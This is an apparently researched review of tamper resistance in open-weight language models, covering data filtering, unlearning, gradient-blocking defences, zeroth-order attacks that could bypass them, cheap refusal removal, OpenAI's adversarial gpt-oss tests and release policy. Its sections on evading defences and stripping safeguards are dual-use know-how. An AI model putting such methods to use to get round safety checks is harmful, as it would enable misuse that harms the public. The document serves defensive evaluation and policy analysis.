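In the experiments, the filtered models improved with further training, though they stayed well below the unfiltered one. Some public descriptions of the work went further than this evidence. In a statement from the University of Oxford, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training.

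Rosati and colleagues' February retest was less favourable. At the second largest of their five step sizes, the strictly filtered model still scored 47.6% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 steps. At the largest, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, about twice as many as TAR lasted at the same step size but far short of 10,000. The two teams used different versions of the test and different training, so the 126-step result does not directly refute the 10,000-step one.

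### The dispute over removing information

In October 2026, some of the same researchers challenged the reasoning behind filtering and unlearning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing all information about a subject guarantees that a model will relearn it slowly. They measured information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help predict another.

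They prove that it gives no such guarantee, using a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs ax. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about the correct answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes the model right every time.

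The model could recover at once because its input already contained everything the task required. A language model trained on filtered data might be similar, because knowing ordinary biology and chemistry could help it learn the missing subject quickly. Mutual information describes what the released model reveals, but the speed of learning also depends on how the model's outputs change when training moves the weights, and two models with identical outputs can differ greatly in this.

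Rosati and colleagues tested this with the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They altered the weights in a way that leaves each model's outputs the same but changes how fast it learns, then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps:

| Model | Steps to 60% accuracy on training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
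| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn slower | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The altered filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The altered unfiltered model learned more slowly than the released filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artefact of how the weights represent the model.

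That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. Accuracy on questions left out of the training is the better sign of regained knowledge, and there the altered filtered model still trailed the released unfiltered one by six points, down from almost 15 before the alteration. Each figure also averages only three runs, which varied by several points. The training lasted only 293 steps and used plain gradient descent, so the results don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps or with the optimisers that most people use.

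Rosati and colleagues limit their claim to these runs and this amount of training. They also say that the mathematical result limits what can be certified, not how useful filtering or unlearning can be. Either one may slow an attacker in practice, but a developer cannot conclude that a model is safe to release solely by showing that the information is gone.

O'Brien and colleagues based their case on measured resistance and did not claim a mathematical guarantee. They presented filtering as one of several layers of protection. They do not appear to have published a reply to the October paper, but their lead author has become more pessimistic for other reasons. In an autumn post, O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models because attackers can still fine-tune them on the filtered-out material or put it in the prompt, and worries that the original paper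 painted "a too rosy picture".

One of the paper's arguments had also become less convincing. In 2025 O'Brien had thought that someone who already had the relevant documents, or a tool to search for them, would gain little from a model that could read them. But by late 2026 AI agents were considerably speeding up O'Brien's own research, even though O'Brien already knew how to program. A capable model that lacks certain facts may likewise greatly help someone who can supply them.

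Evidence from other developers is mixed. According to O'Brien, Anthropic got results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, while OpenAI got negative results. Moonshot AI says it filtered training data for a newer Kimi model to limit its hacking ability, but O'Brien considers the results on the company's private tests weak. Hacking may be harder to filter than biology because much of the knowledge it requires is also needed for ordinary programming.

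## Whether defences built against gradients hold without them

Researchers almost always test tamper-resistant models against fine-tuning with backpropagation. A zeroth-order optimiser might get past some of these defences, depending on whether they change the loss itself or only how its gradient is calculated.

Suppose a model has one weight, a, and the attacker's loss is (a − 1)². At a = 0 the slope is −2, so gradient descent would raise a. If a defence makes backpropagation return zero, gradient descent leaves a at 0. The defence doesn't affect a zeroth-order method, which estimates the slope without backpropagation. It measures the loss at 0.01 and −0.01, gets 0.9801 and 1.0201, and computes a slope of −0.04/0.02 = −2. A defence that changed the loss itself would affect both methods.

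### False security in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem in 2018. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier mislabel it. The usual way to find one is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel by backpropagation, then shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, within a fixed limit. A defence that makes these gradients useless will make this search fail, even if just as many adversarial examples exist as before.

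Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and others made the calculation so long that the gradients vanished or exploded. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

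One defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers' own attack had left the classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues replaced this stepped encoding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to zero.

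In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked image pixels with SPSA, which approximates a gradient from two loss measurements and is the method behind MeZO. The attack cut accuracy from 15% to zero for a defence that compresses images before classifying them, and from 75% to about 10% for PixelDefend, which cleans up images with a second network. Two other defences failed against ordinary gradients once the researchers attacked the whole system, so hidden gradients were not the only reason that earlier tests had been too weak.

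Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, remained effective against SPSA, a gradient-free attack. The classifier was 47% accurate against gradient attacks and 51% accurate against SPSA. SPSA succeeded where gradient attacks had failed on only 0.2% of images. This defence had changed what the model computes, so the attacker gained almost nothing by avoiding gradients.

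Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients, one of which is that a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on hidden gradients, although other researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Running a gradient-free attack is a more direct test, and *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) uses SPSA for this purpose.

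The comparison with language models is imperfect because a small test image contains 3,072 numbers, while a language model has billions of weights. Even on images, Uesato and colleagues found SPSA orders of magnitude less efficient than gradients. However, Malladi and colleagues' theory suggests that the number of weights may matter less than it seems.

### A gate that blocks only the backward pass

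*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately hides gradients in a language model by inserting a fixed component, the safety gate, after the model's last layer. The gate leaves the output almost unchanged in a forward pass, but in a backward pass it blocks the error signal from harmful training examples, so the earlier layers learn nothing from them.

The gate identifies harmful examples by the model's internal activity h, a list of numbers for each token. The developer records this activity for a reference set of harmful examples and constructs a matrix W that maps it close to zero. The ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is then tiny for harmful examples and usually larger for harmless ones. For example, if h had two numbers and harmful examples produced activity only in the first, W could erase the first and keep the second. Activity of (3, 0.01) would then have a ratio of about 0.003,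 and (3, 2) about 0.55. The gate blocks the error signal when the ratio is at or below a threshold the developer fixes before release.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples from each of three collections. Without a defence, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose to between 21.5% and 78%. With the gate, it stayed at its original level of between 1% and 7%, because the developer's reference set included the attacker's examples and the threshold was high enough to block them all. On the hardest collection, the gate also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama.

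The defence depends heavily on the gate staying in place. Huang and colleagues consider a partly protected release, in which the developer publishes most of the weights but shields a small part, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring layers. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass or retrain that part, and they have tested merging only in a preliminary experiment. In an ordinary open-weight release, users can change everything, including the gate. Further training on harmless data can also disable the gate. In one test, it still blocked all harmful examples after small updates but none after large ones.

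Even a gate that nobody can remove has no evident mechanism for stopping a zeroth-order method. Such a method uses only the losses, which stay practically unchanged because the forward pass does. At best, the gate would make tampering cost as much as zeroth-order training on an undefended model. At the 34-fold ratio of GPU-hours used earlier, that would raise Volkov's $0.50 for an eight-billion-parameter model to $17.

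This is an inference from the design, because Huang and colleagues tested only AdamW, a variant of Adam. In their threat model, the attacker can choose any optimiser, but they do not claim that the gate protects against methods other than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### Why curvature should slow both kinds of optimiser

SpecDef and similar defences raise the curvature of the loss, which affects the forward pass as soon as the weights move. MeZO's theory implies that zeroth-order methods should slow down too. With ℓ for the largest curvature and r for the effective rank, the theory bounds the change in loss from one step by roughly

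−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²ℓr‖∇L‖²

This guarantees progress only if

η < 2/(ℓr)

The effective rank r is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest curvature ℓ, so ℓr is their sum. A defence that raises this sum shrinks the largest step size guaranteed to work, and training needs correspondingly more steps. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues prove a similar step-size limit of 1/(ℓr) for zeroth-order training, and a second limit that also shrinks as ℓr grows.

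The billion-weight example from the explanation of effective rank had 100 directions with a curvature of 1 and almost no curvature in the others, for a sum of about 200. If a defence raises the curvature in each of those 100 directions to 10,000, the sum rises to about a million and the zeroth-order step has to shrink about 5,000-fold. If it raises only one of them to 10,000, the sum rises to about 10,200 and the step has to shrink 51-fold.

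Gradient descent's step size depends only on the largest curvature, so it shrinks 10,000-fold in both cases. The zeroth-order method slows down less because it was already 200 times slower, but it does not overtake gradient descent in either case.

No measurement yet supports this reasoning. The formula gives a step size that is sure to work, but larger steps might work too. Zeroth-order methods also measure the loss a short distance from the current weights. If the high curvature came from narrow bumps, these methods might step over bumps that would make the gradient misleading. Uesato and colleagues looked for such an effect in adversarially trained image classifiers and found very little.

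Many other defences neither block gradients outright nor simply raise curvature. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by whether they try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour or to make that learning ruin its general ability. SEAM, which takes the second approach, trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and for general ability point in opposite directions. That opposition is a property of the two losses, so a zeroth-order method that reduces the harmful loss should, on average, do the same damage to general ability. TAR is harder to predict, because a zeroth-order run might pass through weights that the gradient attacks simulated in TAR's training never reached.

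### What a test of a defence should include

The published description of TamperBench's attacks includes no zeroth-order optimiser. Other researchers could add one, because Hossain and colleagues designed the software to accept new attacks. According to Zloczower and colleagues, papers on defences typically fix the attacker's loss, optimiser, amount of data and range of settings in advance.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also calls for "gradient-free" tests, but it uses the term for attacks that involve no training at all. These attacks defeated defences built against fine-tuning.

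Many defences fail even against gradient-based fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each with adapters at three step sizes, changing only the length of the attack. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. In some runs the model regained harmfulness only by losing general ability, and one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. Gradient-free tests matter most for the few defences that survive this kind of attack, because hiding gradients could be why they survive.

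Zeroth-order training is slow, so if it fails to remove refusals from a defended model, the attack may have been too weak. Evaluators should run the same attack for the same time on an undefended copy as a control. If it fails there too, they cannot conclude anything about the defence from the test. The run also has to be long enough. MeZO's main experiments used 20,000 steps, while many tests of defences stop at 1,000 or fewer.

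Before running a full attack, an evaluator could check whether the gradients are accurate. For a random direction z, the slope from backpropagation, z · ∇L, should agree with the slope from two forward passes, [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)]/2ε. In the one-weight example, the first is zero and the second is −2, so the mismatch reveals the defence. The check takes a few passes through the model instead of thousands. Agreement shows only that the gradients are accurate at the weights tested, so the check can't replace a full attack.

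Evaluators should state which optimisers they tried and report harmfulness and general ability at several points in each run, along with the forward passes, GPU-hours and memory used. Athalye and colleagues argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence stronger. A delay can matter for open-weight models, because tamper resistance means increasing the resources an attack needs, but readers can judge whether the delay is useful only if the report states those resources.

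### Unlearning with less precise optimisers

Developers can also use zeroth-order methods to make safeguards last longer. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared optimisers that use different amounts of information about the loss. These included Adam, signSGD (which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry), a zeroth-order method, and a hybrid that alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps and ends with zeroth-order steps.

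They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to forget the text of the Harry Potter books and another to forget a set of BBC news articles. They then either compressed the weights to 4 bits or fine-tuned the model for 100 steps on some of the forgotten text. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model reproduces the text, and knowledge measures how well it answers questions about it, so low scores mean successful forgetting. The results below all use the same unlearning loss:

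| Text | Optimiser | Verbatim recall, before → after compression | Knowledge, before → after relearning | HellaSwag, before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | No unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 50.0% |
| Books | Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 31.0% |
| Books | signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 35.8% |
| Books | Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 44.7% |
| Books | Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 28.4% |
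| News | No unlearning | 58.4 → 34.2 | 64.0 → 54.4 | 56.2% |
| News | Adam | 0.9 → 34.0 | 48.2 → 50.0 | 52.4% |
| News | signSGD | 2.7 → 29.4 | 43.5 → 47.5 | 51.9% |
| News | Zeroth-order | 21.3 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 50.7% |
| News | Hybrid | 8.9 → 8.4 | 35.9 → 32.0 | 49.7% |

Unlearning with Adam appeared to remove nearly all verbatim recall until the model was compressed. On the news articles, compression brought recall back to 34.0, almost the same as for a compressed model without unlearning. The zeroth-order method removed less at first, but its scores did not rise after compression. Unlearning the books took 22.8 minutes with the zeroth-order method and 18.9 with Adam.

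The hybrid's zeros on the books are weak evidence that forgetting can last, because the model was badly damaged. It scored 28.4% on HellaSwag, where guessing earns 25%, and 23.5% on a school science exam, no better than chance. Adam had done similar damage on the books, so the unlearning loss was probably part of the problem. The news results are better evidence, because there the hybrid kept nearly as much general ability as Adam and its recall stayed below 9 after compression.

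Some of the apparent resistance to relearning may be general damage from the relearning itself. In the zeroth-order models, 100 steps of relearning lowered scores on related knowledge that the models were meant to keep, from 36.6 to 21.1 for the books and from 41.2 to 29.0 for the news. With Adam, these scores fell by less than three points for the books and rose for the news. Such damage would make the resulting model less useful to an attacker, but the test used only one short training recipe, and others might not cause it.

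Lang and colleagues also had a model unlearn hazardous biology and then relearn it from 40 examples. The zeroth-order version had forgotten less than the others at the start, but it resisted relearning best after many passes through the examples.

### How random changes smooth the loss

The proposed explanation is that a zeroth-order method does not quite minimise the original loss f. Its estimates average out to the gradient of a smoothed loss,

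f_μ(θ) = average of f(θ + μu) over random directions u

where μ is the size of the random changes. Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.1, but a slight move either way raises it to 2. Another setting has a loss of 0.3, and so do its neighbours. Ordinary training prefers the first setting. After averaging over small random changes, the first has a loss of nearly 2 and the second still has 0.3, so zeroth-order training prefers the second. Compression and brief fine-tuning also change the weights slightly, and they should do less harm there.

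For small changes with normally distributed entries, the smoothed loss is approximately

f(θ) + ½μ² × (sum of the curvatures)

so minimising it penalises curvature. Lang and colleagues offer some evidence that the method ends up somewhere different. When they blended the weights of the Adam and signSGD models in varying proportions, the scores stayed steady, which suggests that both had reached the same region. Blends of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not behave this way. That shows a different destination but not that smoothing led there. The explanation also doesn't cover signSGD, which resisted compression better than Adam without any random changes to the weights.

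### Ten extra steps of safety training

*Aligned but Fragile*, by Liu and colleagues, applies the same idea by adding a short zeroth-order stage to safety training. The stage ran for ten steps after 100 ordinary ones on 800 examples, and added 152 seconds to a run of 1,147 seconds. Compressing the released model to 4 bits had raised its rate of harmful answers from 10.7% to 21.0%. Ordinary safety training reduced the compressed model's rate to 9.0%, and the zeroth-order steps reduced it further to 6.7%, the same as the rate without compression. Using ten more first-order steps instead improved robustness less on average.

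The reported percentages imply a test of 300 requests, so that last fall is seven answers and could be chance. Other results also cast doubt on the explanation. The extra steps barely changed the uncompressed model. If they had smoothed the loss around its weights, the model should have become more resistant to random noise in those weights, because smoothing averages over such noise. But with strong noise, the rate of harmful answers was 12.0% both with and without the extra steps. The improvement after compression may come from small differences in how the weights happened to round.

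A version that concentrated the ten steps on the most sensitive layers did slightly better under noise, with 10.7% harmful answers, but the 4-bit figure stayed at 9.0%. Liu and colleagues tested only compression and noise, without fine-tuning the finished models, so their results cover accidental weakening, not deliberate retraining. Lang and colleagues tested retraining, but with ordinary fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether zeroth-order unlearning would withstand a zeroth-order attacker.

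Smoothing may also conflict with SpecDef, because it favours weights around which the developer's loss curves gently, while SpecDef relies on sharp curvature in the attacker's loss. One model might have both properties, since the two losses are different functions, but the two teams tested their methods separately.

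## What cheap tampering implies for decisions to release weights

No published defence has reliably kept a model's refusals in place once outsiders had its weights. A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to consider what the model could do without its refusals. Release may still be justified, because the altered model may add little to what people can already do, and open weights have benefits that hosted models lack.

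### Why the altered model is the one to assess

The argument has four premises:

1. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can change them, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor monitor their use.
2. Removing refusals costs little compared with what a determined wrongdoer would spend.
3. One person can do the work and share the result, so later users need neither the money nor the skill.
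4. A developer should take account of what people will foreseeably do with its model.

If all four hold, the developer should assess the model with its refusals removed. Refusal rates for the model as released still matter for ordinary users, such as a teenager asking about self-harm, but they are a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

Few people dispute the first premise. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues for open weights but concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks" because they leave the developer's control.

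The second premise is well supported for refusals, but less so for knowledge the developer filtered out of the pretraining data or skills the model never had. A developer therefore needs to assess the model without its refusals, a version almost anyone could obtain, and also after expensive further training that few could afford.

The third premise is weaker for very large models such as Kimi K3 because few people can afford to run them, although a company could host an altered copy for others.

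The fourth premise is a value judgement. Makers of computers and programming tools are not usually held responsible for crimes people commit with them, and some advocates of openness would treat developers who release model weights the same way. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

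Another objection is that a criminal needs more than a dangerous answer, so a model's test scores can overstate the harm from releasing it, though less so for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Governments can also strengthen the other obstacles to these crimes, for example by having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, which helps no matter which model a criminal uses.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

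OpenAI assessed altered versions of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated an adversary with a computing budget of at least $1 million, more than 2,000 times what it cost to remove Kimi K2.5's refusals. The adversary could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI reports that the original training took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $6 million, so even the low end of the adversary's budget was about a sixth of the original cost.

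The team removed the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology version also learned to make better use of a web browser. OpenAI compared its scores with those of human experts:

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above |
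| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answer | between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a stronger baseline | below both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | below |

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology requires a model to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model was good at written questions but still weak at working out why an experiment had failed. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 only on the test of practical know-how. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, and the altered model did about as well as o3 on them on average.

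Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The cheapest kind of tampering therefore accounted for much of the gain, and the specialist training added less. Spending more on tampering may add little danger, or the team's training data may have been too limited to show what that spending could achieve.

Cybersecurity training made even less difference. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The team trained it on 264 hacking exercises and tested it on a separate set written for professionals. The trained model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model broke through any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

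An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine could run that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would attract attention.

The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them came close to the altered gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned these three models for harm, and doing so would probably have raised their scores. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but also means that nobody had measured how dangerous the existing models could become.

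OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and judged both versions to be below "High". The company then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

### What one developer's test can establish

OpenAI chose the threshold, the tests and the methods of attack, and it had an interest in releasing the model. But it asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. It declined, for example, to repeat every test with software that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little further gain.

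Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools. They did not try further pretraining, which might have restored some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

Comparison with o3 was also a fairly lenient standard by the time of the release. OpenAI had already begun treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Accepting more capability in that product was reasonable because the company could monitor it and restrict who used it, but a model weaker than o3 could still be harmful.

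The weights also remain available while attack methods improve. The test covered what OpenAI could do in mid-2025, and someone with better data or tools can later make the same weights more dangerous. A developer could allow for this by requiring the altered model to stay well below the danger threshold.

Despite these limits, the test was much more informative than a refusal rate. Few developers could match its budget, but any company that can train a large model can also remove its refusals and repeat the capability tests.

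### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, releasing a second may add little harm, even if both are dangerous. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on which other open models are available at the time. When OpenAI began its biology tests, it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and in SecureBio's tests the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work and closed much of the gap, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss even though its own abilities had not changed.

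Wallace and colleagues warn that relying on marginal risk alone could let many small increases in risk add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers consider a three-point increase negligible. Ten releases that each beat the previous best by three points would raise the top score to 70, even though developers would consider each increase negligible. A limit on absolute risk would stop the increases at a chosen score.

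Advocates of openness can reply that one developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor releases a similar model anyway. The public then bears the same risk, and the cautious developer's users lose the benefits. An absolute limit works best when it applies to every developer that could cross it, which requires an agreement or a law. Until one exists, a developer near the limit has to estimate how soon someone else would publish an equivalent model.

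Models with similar test scores can also differ in how many people are able to use them. Gpt-oss-120b runs on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs several. A model that matches its predecessors but is much cheaper to run gives the same abilities to many more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not account for possible differences in how easy models are to run and fine-tune.

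### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are not far behind closed ones, withholding the weights of a dangerous model delays the spread of its abilities but does not prevent it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimated the delay for hacking at four to seven months. The institute had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

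The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The main network had about 20 machines. The attack on it had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
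| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on short tasks that both models always solved. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this hardly interfered with the testing because the testers asked again.

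AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and none had the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate applies only to hacking. An earlier AISI report used other organisations' data to put the general lag at four to eight months.

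Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, had suggested that the opposite might happen, with rising costs and greater secrecy lengthening the lag.

The institute treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November, but the institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Closed models may also have moved further ahead since. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built.

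### Attackers already use open models

In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that capable open models were giving attackers alternatives to monitored services. By November, the effect was visible in attacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned organisations that criminals were using AI agents that security professionals had built to test defences.

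*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The agency blamed the increase on the wide availability of the agent software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so closed models contributed too. The agency did not break the attacks down by type of model or say how many attackers had removed a model's safeguards. Some would not have needed to, since Kimi K3, as released, helped government testers with offensive work.

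The agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. They are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Critics of openness can cite real attackers using open models, though advocates can respond that better security would have stopped most of the harm. The report does not show how many of these attacks would have happened without open models.

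### What open weights make possible

The benefits of open weights also depend on people's freedom to run and alter a model. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines instead of sending them to an AI company. A business can adapt a model to its work and keep using the same version for years. AISI lists these advantages alongside the risks, and adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Most of the evidence on how refusals work and fail comes from experiments on open models.

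The industry letter emphasises competition. Customers who can switch hosts or run a model themselves have more bargaining power and are less likely to lose what they have built if a supplier changes its terms. Countries can also build on open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that six national model projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, rely wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral.

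Open models would not necessarily end Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, though. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that Chinese companies make most of the widely used open models, so Europe could end up relying on Chinese suppliers instead of American ones.

There is also an economic argument against open weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that free models discourage investment in more advanced ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The effect of open models on investment matters for how much society would lose by restricting open releases, though it does not bear directly on misuse.

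A small model that runs on a laptop may offer most of the privacy and adaptability that a company needs, while the most capable models carry the most serious risks. A developer could therefore release the weights of its smaller models and offer its largest one only as a hosted service.

### Comparing the options

If the altered model passes worst-case testing, releasing the weights preserves all the benefits of openness. But testing protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights when the model fails. Developers have less room to explain away a bad score if they commit to a threshold in advance and let outsiders check the result.

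Delaying the release of weights lets defenders use a model before attackers can alter it. For example, a developer could offer a capable model through its own service for six months, give software companies early access to find and fix flaws, and then publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model further only after assessing its risks and demonstrating its safety. The proposal fits the evidence on tampering because the developer hosts the model first and can still withdraw it at that stage.

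A delay is useful only if defenders use the time, and only until someone else publishes a comparable model. Open models are four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, so a frontier developer cannot count on a delay much longer than that. Sharing weights with a limited group can also lead to leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

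Filtering the pretraining data can remove some dangerous knowledge before release, though researchers disagree about how well the effect withstands further training. OpenAI's experience suggests partial filtering achieves little. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biological data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not conflict with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove a narrower subject almost completely.

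A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it only while the weights stay secret. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that closed-model companies spend heavily to prevent theft. A thief could remove the model's refusals as cheaply as someone who had downloaded the weights legally.

Hosting also exposes customers to decisions that others make. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to two of its models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. A company running published weights on its own machines would have kept working.

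A government could also place duties on the companies that distribute or run models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* favours focusing on firms that provide access. Sites that store weights could remove versions advertised for criminal use, and companies that run models for others could check customers and investigate abuse. The sites might achieve the most by acting against the few accounts that repackage altered models in bulk.

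Such duties would not affect private copies, and operators could move to countries without them. A site would also have to distinguish criminal uses from legitimate ones, such as security research or fiction that an ordinary model refuses to write. Duties on companies that run models would matter most for very large models, because few people can run those themselves.

### US policy since 2024

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that governments, including those in Brussels and Beijing, have promoted open AI but largely failed to address its risks. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency advised against restricting open weights at that time because it considered the evidence of added risk insufficient. According to Longterm Wiki's *NTIA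 report on open-weight AI models*, the government was to collect evidence, weigh risks against benefits, and then act if necessary.

The administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its limits on exporting model weights as the first of their kind. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule did not cover weights that a developer had made public, which gave developers abroad a reason to publish them. A developer could therefore avoid the controls by releasing a model's weights to everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to exclude. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

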